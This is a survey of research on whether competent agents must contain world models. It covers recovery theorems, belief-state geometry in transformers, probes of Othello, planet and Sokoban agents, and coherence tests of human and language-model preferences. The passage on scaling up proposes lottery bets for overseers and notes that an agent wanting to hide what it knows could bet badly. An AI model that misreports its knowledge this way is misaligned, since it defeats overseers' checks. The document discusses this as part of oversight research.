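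Nayebi's first theorem applies this to the same kind of either-or goal in a fully visible world. The observer adds up how often the agent chooses each side across all the cut-offs, instead of looking for a single switch. The average error of the recovered model again shrinks as the number of trials grows, but not to zero. If the average regret is 0.04, the average error could still be about 0.04 however long the goals are, because the agent could be ignorant of a few transitions and make up for it on others. This guarantee is weaker than the original, but it describes the agents in the experiment better, because they did well on most goals and failed badly on some.

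Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, still required competence on every goal and added only randomness in the agent's choices. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two buttons by coin toss always achieves at least half of the best possible success. Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.04 and a hundred pushes, the error bound rises from 0.05 to about 0.08.

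Cifuentes also found simpler goals. The original goals allow for every order in which the door could open and stay shut, and with 20 pushes there are 184,756 orders with exactly ten openings. With the simpler goals, the robot only has to choose between two series, such as betting that the door opens on a single push or that it stays shut three times in a row. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, it stays shut three times in a row 34% of the time, so the robot should bet on that. But it stays shut four times in a row only 24% of the time, so if offered that series instead, the robot should bet on a single opening. These two choices are enough to place the probability between 0.28 and 0.32. An agent therefore needs to be good at far fewer goals than the first theorem seemed to require.

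### Worlds the agent can't fully see

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't see the state it is in. There are now two answers, which differ because they concern different goals.

Cifuentes stated the goals in terms of the hidden states and found that the whole model is still recoverable. This holds even in a world where every state looks the same, because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it often enough, so the only decision that requires knowledge is which button to press at the start. The agent might achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if speed mattered. It can also fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes, because the probabilities make no difference to such goals in a world where every state looks the same.

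Nayebi used the bets on future observations described earlier. For example, the robot might bet on whether it will see the door open at least once in two pushes. The second theorem shows that an agent with low average regret must be right in most tests where the odds clearly favour one answer.

These bets don't reveal the probabilities themselves. A robot bets yes whether it gives the door a 60% or a 90% chance of opening. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities, but on every test the best bet is the same in both.

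The third theorem's solution is to offer the agent a choice between betting on the door and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An observer might try lotteries with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and note where the agent begins to prefer the lottery. With these ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. This bound loosens quickly for imperfect agents. With an average regret of 0.04, it is about 0.29, which is too loose to distinguish a 60% chance from an 85% one.

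The recovered numbers are predictions for particular tests, and the observer has to repeat the procedure for each new test. Nayebi's fourth theorem gives conditions for recovering a compact rule that updates all the predictions after each action and observation. The rule has to be linear, and the observer has to be able to question the agent from a suitable set of histories. In practice, these conditions limit the method to small tasks that can be restarted, such as a fixed office procedure.

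According to the fifth theorem, which concerns memory, a competent agent can't confuse histories that call for opposite bets. The theorem also bounds how often this confusion can occur. Suppose an experimenter draws pairs of histories and tests at random, and the agent's average regret is 0.04. Then at most 12% of all draws can be ones where the agent confuses the two histories even though the right bets are opposite and each would win at least 75% of the time.

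Even exact knowledge of every transition probability leaves some counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose the robot pushed the door and it opened. The chances of success for pushing and for pulling don't determine whether the door would also have opened if the robot had pulled instead, because they don't show whether both actions work on the same occasions. Nayebi proves that perfect performance on the original either-or goals doesn't determine this either.

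### How much a single goal reveals

The either-or goals isolate one probability at a time, and few agents outside a proof would pursue them. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) considered these goals unnatural and asked how much an observer learns from an agent whose single, ordinary goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

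They assume that the observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which action the agent takes in each state, and that this policy is optimal. This gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. The result is the same for every reward function except one that gives all states the same reward.

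The proof is a counting argument. An agent that chooses one of m actions in each of n states has mⁿ possible policies. Swapping the labels on the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where a different policy is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the set of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

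For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The world has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the observer gets about a fortieth of a bit for each. Watching an agent pursue one goal, even perfectly, therefore reveals very little about the environment. Richens and colleagues could recover the rest only because their agents pursued many goals.

The result is consistent with the theorem about immediate goals, even though it also covers some agents that look only one step ahead. The 46 bits are comparisons, such as that pushing works better than pulling in a given state, and these needn't bound how often pushing works.

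The calculation applies to optimal agents that have no memory and see the whole state. Harwood and colleagues name less perfect agents as the next problem. The observer must also know that the policy is optimal. Someone who didn't know how well the policy worked would learn nothing about the environment from it.

### When competence is patchy

All these methods infer facts about the world from the assumption that the agent is good at its goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no realistic agent is good at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues prove this for agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which the agent's failure rate is higher.

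Small flaws can compound. If a bad habit reduces an agent's chance of success by 1% each time it performs some step, then its chance of achieving a goal that repeats the step 100 times is 37% of the best possible, and with 500 repetitions it is less than 1% of the best possible.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes the maximum depth in advance. They also correctly point out that for any failure rate below 1, the recovered model becomes as accurate as one likes if the goals are deep enough. But an imperfect agent of the kind Lu and colleagues consider can't keep its failure rate below a fixed level at every depth, so in practice the accuracy will stop improving at some depth.

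An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent is competent can also end up with a false model, one that only rationalises what the agent does. Suppose a robot keeps taking a route through the sticky door when a longer route would serve it better. Its choice would make sense if the door opened 90% of the time, so an observer who trusts the robot might conclude that it does. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a different world in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

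The false model might still be what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, their algorithm returns that model, whether or not it's accurate. But the robot might instead know about the door and be bad at planning routes, and its choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. They offer the agent a series of bets, work out the range of probabilities that its answers imply, and certify the transition if the true probability lies in that range. The observer must therefore already know the true probability, from a simulator or from good data. This means the method can check what an agent has learned about a known environment, but can't be used to learn about an unknown one.

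In their first experiment, they tested ten agents in a world with 20 states and 5 actions, and found that the estimates for certified transitions were much more accurate than those for uncertified ones. The selection step explains much of this difference, because a transition could be certified only if its true probability was in the implied range.

Their second experiment is more informative because it checks whether certificates predict success at another task. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and some paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When it had to write on the paper, it wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops. The experiment used only one maze, and the agent again planned with a model that the researchers had built in.

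### Containing information and using a model

Suppose an engineer writes a table listing the right button for every either-or goal in a world of 20 states and 5 actions. With 100 cut-offs for each of the 2,000 transitions, the table would have 200,000 entries. If the engineer also added directions from any state to any other, an agent that looked up its answers would perform perfectly on these goals, and the recovery algorithm would work flawlessly on it. Yet nothing in the table predicts what will happen next, and the agent would be unable to handle any other kind of goal.

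Richens and colleagues are careful to claim only that the policy encodes a world model. Their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses one to plan. In the terms of the earlier sections, the conclusion is behavioural, although it can look structural. Whatever produces the agent's choices must contain the information they reveal, but the theorem doesn't show where that information is or whether any one component holds it.

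A defender could argue that no real agent is a table like this, but the argument needs an extra premise about what selection favours, which the recovery theorems don't supply. The argument would be that the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that a system with limited memory would have to compress the table, and the obvious way is to store the 2,000 probabilities and calculate the bets when needed. This is plausible, and it resembles the reasoning behind Wentworth's repair, which relies heavily on the need to save memory.

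Changing the environment could test whether an agent plans with a model or relies on a table. Suppose someone repairs the sticky door so that it opens 80% of the time, and the agent practises briefly on a few bets about it. An agent that plans with a model should then also change its answers to all the other bets about the door and its route through the warehouse, while one that relies on a table should improve only on the bets it practised.

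Conversely, some agents have a good model but plan so badly that their choices don't reveal it. Researchers may still find such a model by probing the agent's internal activity. Behavioural recovery, however, works on systems whose internals are secret, and it doesn't involve training a separate probe, which might itself have learned what it seems to find in the agent.

### Scaling up

Richens and colleagues hope overseers could one day extract a world model from an agent that knows more than they do, and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. Agents that can pursue long series of goals worry safety researchers most, and the method would be most accurate for those agents.

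The worlds in their experiment and in those of Lu and colleagues have between 20 and 625 states. The number of transitions to test grows with the square of the number of states, so a world with a million states and ten actions has ten trillion. An observer of a large system would have to test only the few that matter.

Nayebi suggests lottery bets for the most advanced agents, because they work one question at a time and don't require a list of states. An overseer might ask a coding agent whether it would rather bet that its change will pass every test or take a lottery with an 80% chance of winning. This needs the further bridging assumption that the agent is trying to win, because an agent that wanted to hide what it knew could bet badly. The guarantee is already loose at an average regret of 0.04, so the overseer would first have to show that the agent bets extremely well on questions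 with known answers.

A more modest next step would be to use agents that other researchers have already trained to follow arbitrary goals written in the same formal logic. Richens and colleagues point out that these agents fit their setting exactly. Many of the goals would be new to the agents, so success would be hard to attribute to memorised answers.

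## Do the internal states of trained networks match theoretical predictions?

Researchers have to look at an agent's activations, the numbers that the units of its neural network produce as they process an input, to find out where the agent stores the information its choices reveal and how it uses that information. In simple enough settings, theory predicts the pattern those numbers should form.

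### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually start with a probe, like the ones used to read the Othello board. Suppose they want to know whether a network that steers a robot around the warehouse with the sticky door keeps track of the door. They record the network's activations at thousands of moments, label each recording "open" or "shut", and train a probe on some of them. If the probe labels the rest correctly, the activations contain information about whether the door is open.

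But the probe may have computed the feature itself. A large enough probe could learn to recognise an open door from raw camera images, without using the robot's network at all. Linear probes are less able to do this, because they can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers also need a null baseline, which they can get by applying the same kind of probe to an untrained network or by shuffling the labels.

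To test whether the network also uses the information, researchers change the activations and observe the effects. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out a standard for such tests, under which a network implements a computation if changes to the network's parts have the same effects as changes to the matching parts of the computation.

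One of their example algorithms takes four binary digits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same answer. The input 0, 0, 1, 0 gives 0 because only the first pair matches, and 0, 1, 1, 1 gives 0 because only the second pair matches. Suppose researchers run a network on the first input but replace the activations that supposedly record the first check with those from the second input. Neither pair then counts as matching, so the output should be 1, even though both inputs normally give 0.

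The result of such a test depends on which activations researchers match to which variable. Geiger and colleagues warn that researchers will find too many representations if the rules for matching are too loose.

Richens and colleagues have a different worry, that a test for a world model can come close to assuming the model it is meant to find. Researchers might, for example, conclude that the robot has a world model if it takes the long way round after they edit its activations so that an open door registers as shut. This test assumes that the agent will respond consistently to such edits. But an agent that responded sensibly to every such edit would be competent in a wide range of altered worlds, and Richens and Everitt had already proved in 2024 that such an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment.

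This is a good objection to assuming consistency, but a weaker one to observing it. The robot could have ignored the edit and driven on through the door, so its detour is evidence about that edit. The reasoning becomes circular if the researchers assume that the robot would respond just as sensibly to edits they never tried. They can reduce this risk by deriving the expected structure from the training data before examining the network.

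### The geometry of belief

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Their main experiment used Mess3, a random process that has three hidden states and produces an endless string of the letters A, B and C.

Suppose that at each step the process stays in its current state 70% of the time and moves to each of the other two 15% of the time. It then emits the letter matching its new state 60% of the time and each of the other two letters 20% of the time. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After an A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first state to 60% and lowers the others to 20%. If a B follows, the probabilities become about 32%, 51% and 17%.

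Each such set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. A new letter maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner, and the next letter does the same to that copy. The points for all possible strings therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

A good predictor should need these beliefs for much the same reason that Nayebi's competent agents need memory. If two strings lead to different beliefs, they imply different probabilities for what comes next, so a network that treated them the same would eventually predict worse.

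Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter, without any information about the hidden states. They used linear regression to look for the triangle in its residual stream, the running list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The result closely resembled the predicted fractal, even when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The match also improved gradually over training, so it didn't come from the network's design alone.

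This was a severe test, because few rival explanations predict that particular fractal. One rival is that the network represents only the odds for the next letter, which in Mess3 have nearly the same geometry as the beliefs. A second process separates the two. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. An observer gives even odds for the next bit whether they are sure it is the first random bit or sure it is the second, but these are different beliefs. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-bit odds accounted for 31%.

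That match appeared only when the regression used all the layers together. The theory allows this but didn't predict where in the network the beliefs would be represented, so this test was less strict than the one on Mess3.

Good prediction doesn't require the linear format. Shai and colleagues point out that Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The selection criterion allows both designs, and training by gradient descent produced the linear one. However, the processes had only three to five hidden states, and the researchers didn't intervene on the beliefs to see whether the network used them.

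### What later work changed

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a transformer computes these beliefs. Bayes' rule updates the belief one letter at a time, because the effect of each letter depends on the belief before it. A transformer's attention mechanism instead adds up contributions from all the earlier letters at once.

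Piotrowski and colleagues worked out the best approximation available to such a mechanism. It starts from one third for each state and adds the correction that each earlier letter would justify by itself. For an A followed by a B, this gives about 35%, 53% and 13%, whereas the exact beliefs are about 32%, 51% and 17%. Across all strings, the approximate beliefs form a different fractal from the exact ones. They found the approximate fractal in the middle of the network, just after attention, and the exact one at the end. The task seems to have determined the network's final representation, while the architecture determined the intermediate steps. Researchers who compare the middle layers of two networks with different architectures might therefore find a mismatch even if both networks end with the same beliefs.

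A network might need many dimensions to represent beliefs about a complicated world. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five small processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream of 432 possible symbols. A network that tracked every combination of the five states would need 242 dimensions, but one that tracked each process separately would need only 10.

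Capturing 95% of the variation in the network's activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. That is close to the 10 predicted for separate tracking and far from the 135 predicted for joint tracking. The network had only 120 dimensions, too few for joint tracking, but a network with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

The team then replaced some symbols with random ones. This makes beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking them separately loses information. The networks still used about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and when there was a lot of noise, they later used more. RNNs and LSTMs, which are older kinds of network, also tended to track the processes separately, though less cleanly when they were wide.

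These results are some of the best evidence that gradient descent tends to produce compact summaries, even when they are somewhat less accurate. Nayebi's proof that two agents will share a memory structure has to assume that their memories are minimal, and here training produced something close to a minimal memory without anyone requiring it. But the researchers built the data from separate parts, and some real environments may fit that description better than others.

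*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) ran the test on text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, each assigned a place on a ring. About every 20 tokens (words or parts of words), the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the text alone.

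An ideal observer with full access to the model that wrote the text could identify the active direction 76% of the time, and a linear probe on the smaller network identified it 58% of the time. The probe's fit to the ideal observer's beliefs had an R² of 0.49, where 1 would be perfect. But R² was 0.41 for a control network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random among the eight. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and little of it from learning which direction tends to follow which.

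Jerpelea also found that the network's average activations for the eight directions lay on a ring in the right order, then realised that this could be an artefact. Just after a switch, the activations still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, and this alone would make the averages for neighbouring directions more similar. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the obvious ring disappeared. A more targeted search found a plane in which the true order explained 38% of the variation, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. An average order would explain two sevenths, or 29%, so the ring is probably real but faint.

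### Planets without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a much less encouraging result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then asked whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which a planet's future follows from the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies in its system.

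The researchers use what they call an inductive bias probe instead of reading activations. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some rules over others when a small amount of data fits many. In Othello, for instance, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers assign a random 0 or 1 to every position, train the network a little further on a small sample of games with these labels, and see what it predicts for other games. They repeat this with many random assignments. A network that generalises based on positions should give the same answer for two games that have reached the same position, and should often give different answers for games that haven't.

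A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating matching positions alike, and an untrained one scored 0.71. For distinguishing different positions, the trained network scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. So learning to predict the game gave the network no useful bias towards the board. This is compatible with the success of probes at reading the board from such a network, because its activations may contain the board without the network relying on it to learn something new.

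Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on just enough of the board to determine the legal next moves. When they trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. Perfect prediction would eventually require the rest of the board too. But a transformer can look back at all the earlier moves on every turn, so it may work out what it needs each time instead of maintaining a complete board.

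For the planets, the researchers trained the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the Newtonian state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones. They also trained it to predict the strength of gravity, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of these formulas didn't involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had been given the true state.

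*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) replied that the setup had made Newton's law hard to learn. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. In the published network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the symbols' representations with an R² of only 0.86, which makes the distances needed to calculate gravity unreliable.

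Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and the force of gravity with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the 100-position network Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the two-position network Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately over long periods.

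This is good evidence that the inputs and architecture affect which structure training selects, even when the underlying physics is the same. It only partly answers Vafa's challenge. In the simplified data, every sun pulls equally hard, so force depends on position alone. Even the "wrong" network scored about 0.9. The evidence also comes from linear probes, which don't show whether the network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

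The two networks also don't refute the idea that each phenomenon has a unique natural summary. For one planet orbiting a known sun, the planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse, together with the planet's position and direction of travel along it, determines its velocity. Each description can therefore be converted into the other, though gravity also applies where nothing moves in an ellipse.

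### What reward selects

Agents trained by reward have to act well, which may require knowing less about the world than predicting it does, or knowing different things. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) compares training by reward with training by prediction on TurboSens, a simulated jet engine. The engine's hidden wear builds up slowly, and a layer of dirt masks it until the agent cleans the dirt off.

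A network trained by reward tracked the engine's dirt, which its maintenance decisions depended on, and discarded information about wear. A network trained without reward to predict its own observations of the same engine recovered the wear better but ignored the dirt. This fits Nayebi's point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test. It also counts against any version of the convergence claim that says networks trained on the same data will learn the same model, whatever their training objective.

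The researchers combined the two by training a network on prediction, freezing it, and then training a decision-maker on top of it. The combined system earned as much reward as the network trained entirely on reward, and it kept more information about the wear. The reward-trained network had therefore lost information it could have kept without performing worse.

An agent can even do well with a built-in world model that is wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that learn to predict how their own internal state will change with each action. They ran these predictions forward and compared them with the internal states the agents formed from what actually happened. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, two leading designs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards using camera images as input,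 even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps.

TD-MPC2 also has components that learn directly which actions and situations lead to reward. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these and planned with the predictions alone, performance fell sharply on two of the three tasks. The removed components had been compensating for the bad model. Agents that received exact positions and speeds instead of images had much better models and could plan with them.

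An ordinary probe can miss this kind of failure. In a simulation where the researchers added errors only to the predicted changes, probes still recovered the current state perfectly while the reward fell. A world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues must predict what actions will do, so a representation of where things are isn't enough. These failures don't contradict their theorem, since it concerns agents that can pursue many long goals, and most of these agents had learned a single task.

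Sokoban seems to demand more, because the player of this puzzle game must push boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent called DRC, which learned the game from rewards and has no built-in model or planning procedure.

Researchers used probes to find concepts in an agent's activations that would be useful for planning, and tracked how the agent formed plans from them. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans emerged at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to play better when given extra time to compute before moving. The agent's planning resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once, along several paths in parallel.

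Bush and colleagues thus had evidence from a probe, an intervention and a separate change in performance that planning would explain. Their result is an example of reward alone producing internal structure that nobody designed. A lookup table is an unlikely explanation for this agent, since extra time wouldn't improve a table's performance. A plan must also reflect something about what pushes do, but finding one doesn't show how accurate or complete the agent's model of the game is. Sokoban players who don't look ahead can make irreversible mistakes, whereas an agent can keep a pole upright by reacting to its current tilt and speed. A selection theorem for planning would therefore probably need a condition such as the possibility of irreversible mistakes.

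## Do selected agents choose as coherence theorems say?

Researchers rewarded the Sokoban agent for solving puzzles, so they knew its goal. With most agents, an observer sees only the choices and has to work out whether they serve any goal. Coherence theorems give conditions under which choices fit some goal, and researchers have tested whether people and language models meet those conditions.

### What the theorems prove

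One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a gamble's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Roughly, the coherence theorems imply that if no other strategy dominates an agent's strategy, the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities.

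The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose Ana would pay $10 to swap her bicycle for a guitar, $10 to swap the guitar for a camera, and $10 to swap the camera for the bicycle. She starts with the bicycle and $100. If a dealer keeps offering her these trades in turn, she has the same bicycle and $70 after three trades, and a guitar and no money after ten. No utility function fits her choices, because it would have to assign the guitar a higher number than the bicycle, the camera a higher number than the guitar, and the bicycle a higher number than the camera. Preferences without such cycles are transitive.

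Even with a dealer available, Ana has lost out only if she cares about what she ends up with and not about the trading itself. If she enjoys haggling, it may have been worth the $30 to her.

### Coherence without a goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based an objection on that condition. If an outcome can be an agent's entire history, every possible agent maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does at each point and 0 to everything else. Even a robot that twitches at random maximises a function of this kind. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. So a coherence theorem alone can't establish that a capable agent will be goal-directed, in the sense of consistently making certain outcomes more likely.

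Grace (2021) argued against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. One reply to the objection appeals to selection. An environment that grades an agent on where it ends up will penalise going round in circles, so training should remove any preference for circular histories. This is a good argument about agents trained on outcomes, but it depends mostly on the assumption that training grades outcomes. Anyone who tests for coherence therefore also has to decide beforehand what counts as an outcome.

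Wentworth doubts that a single utility function is the right way to describe a goal. He argues for a set of utilities instead, one for each of several "subagents". Suppose Ana and Ben share their belongings, and accept a trade only if it makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off. Ana likes a new bicycle best, then their old bicycle, then a guitar. Ben likes the guitar best, then the new bicycle, then the old one. They will swap the old bicycle for the new one. But Ana will veto swapping either bicycle for the guitar, and Ben will veto swapping the guitar for either bicycle.

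If we read these refusals as indifference, the household values the guitar as much as each bicycle, even though it values the new bicycle more than the old one. No single utility function allows that. No dealer can money-pump the household, though, because it only accepts trades that help somebody and harm nobody. What it ends up with depends on what it already has, so an agent with internal state can behave like several bargainers, each with their own utility function. Wentworth finds that this matches human values surprisingly well.

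He also points out that the theorems assign utilities only to outcomes an agent can bet on. People care about things like whether a friend is truly happy, and nobody could settle a bet on that.

### How to test a finite set of choices

The simplest test is to offer an agent a choice between every pair of items and check for cycles. Its power depends on how often an agent choosing at random would pass. If the items are a bicycle, a guitar and a camera, only two of the eight possible results are cycles, so a random agent passes 75% of the time. It passes about 12% of the time with five items and about 0.24% with seven.

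Economists often use budgets instead. When a shopper picks one bundle of goods but could have afforded another, the choice reveals a preference for the first. The generalised axiom of revealed preference extends this to chains of choices. If a chain reveals a preference for bundle X over bundle Y, the shopper must never pick Y when X would have cost less. As Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, a finite set of choices satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits them all. This is Afriat's theorem, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) dates to 1967.

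Suppose a shopper has $100 in each of two rounds. In the first, meat costs $1 a unit and tomatoes $2, and she buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. In the second, the prices are reversed, and she buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. In each round she could have bought the other bundle for $80. She has therefore revealed a preference for each bundle over the other, which breaks the axiom.

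The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such violations are. To calculate it, we shrink every budget to the same fraction of its size when working out what the shopper could have afforded, and find the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. Here the index is 0.8, which means roughly that she wasted up to a fifth of her money. A score of 1 normally means no violations, although *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out an exception when a comparison depends on two bundles costing exactly the same.

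Two rounds are a weak test, because a shopper who picks a random point on each of these budget lines breaks the axiom only one time in nine. With 25 rounds there are 300 pairs of budgets, and any pair whose lines cross could reveal a violation. If prices stayed the same and only her income changed, the lines would never cross and any choices would pass.

Even a test with many rounds has little power to detect simple rules. Someone who always spends half her money on each good gets a perfect score, whatever the prices. Tests with only two goods also can't reveal a cycle like Ana's, in which every pair of choices is consistent but all three together are not. As Chen and colleagues note, if no two choices in such a test contradict each other directly, longer chains of choices can't either.

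### People

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a budget test to a large sample of people in the Netherlands. Each participant divided tokens between two accounts 25 times, each time with a new budget line drawn at random by a computer. Consistency varied markedly within and between social groups. Participants whose consistency score was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth on average. In an earlier version of the study, this difference barely changed after the researchers controlled for income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and personality.

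The less consistent participants were poorer, which is roughly what one would expect if incoherent choices cost people money outside the laboratory. But the wealth could also come first, for instance if managing savings gives people practice at this kind of decision. If selection for coherence does operate on households, it is weak enough to leave plenty of inconsistent ones.

Coherence theorems allow any utility function, whereas the Kelly rule specifies one for each kind of game. Suppose a woman with $1,000 bets repeatedly on a fair coin. In an additive game, she wins $300 or loses $250 on each toss. She gains $25 a toss on average and should keep playing, provided she can cover a run of losses. In a multiplicative game, each toss raises her wealth by 30% or cuts it by 25%. Her average gain is still 2.5% a toss, but a win and a loss leave her with 97.5% of what she had, so in the long run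 she loses about 1.3% a toss. The first toss is identical in both games, so someone with a fixed attitude to risk would treat it the same in both, but someone who maximises long-run growth would accept it in the additive game and refuse it in the multiplicative one.

In 2021 Meder and colleagues had a small group of volunteers gamble under both kinds of rule. The volunteers became more risk-averse when gains and losses multiplied, and came close to the attitudes that maximise growth. So people can adapt their betting in the direction the Kelly rule predicts. But the experiment doesn't show that selection produced this ability, because it removed nobody for betting badly. The volunteers may just have learned how each game worked.

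### Language models

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the 25-round budget test with four pairs of goods, including risky assets and food. It scored higher than the 347 Americans in a parallel experiment. But its scores fell significantly when the researchers quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which left the budgets unchanged. They also fell when it had to pick from eleven fixed options. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average scores between 0.953 and 1.000 for four newer models in choices about risk, compared with 0.881 to 0.980 in human studies. All four models did significantly better than simulated random choosers.

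High scores could still come from a rule such as always splitting the money equally. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore also tests whether a model ranks an investment with a higher expected return and lower risk above one that is worse on both counts. A chooser could be perfectly transitive and still rank the worse investment higher every time.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went far beyond two goods. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They put each question in both orders, usually ten times each, and fitted a utility function to the answers. In their model, each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

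P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x's mean is higher by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 92% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if choices were random. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore predict free choices much less well than the low rate of cycles might suggest.

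In most such studies, the model's choice has no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models begin the task they had chosen. Cycles again became rarer as models became more capable, so the trend doesn't depend entirely on hypothetical questions. However, several models strongly tended to pick an option because of its position.

### Wording, order and averages

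*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) re-examined a result from Mazeika's team that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when the response scale had no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when a neutral option was added.

Valuing all lives equally is coherent, so this is mainly a problem for claims about what the model values. It also affects the broader claim, because the two question formats imply different utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues had found similar rankings across seven languages and several ways of wording and labelling the question, but every version forced the model to choose.

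The order of the options can also affect the choice. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. Mazeika's team interpret this as indifference, expressed this way because the model had to pick one. Their evidence is that in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. This is convincing for the car, and averaging over both orders then correctly gives 50–50, but averaging can also hide real inconsistency.

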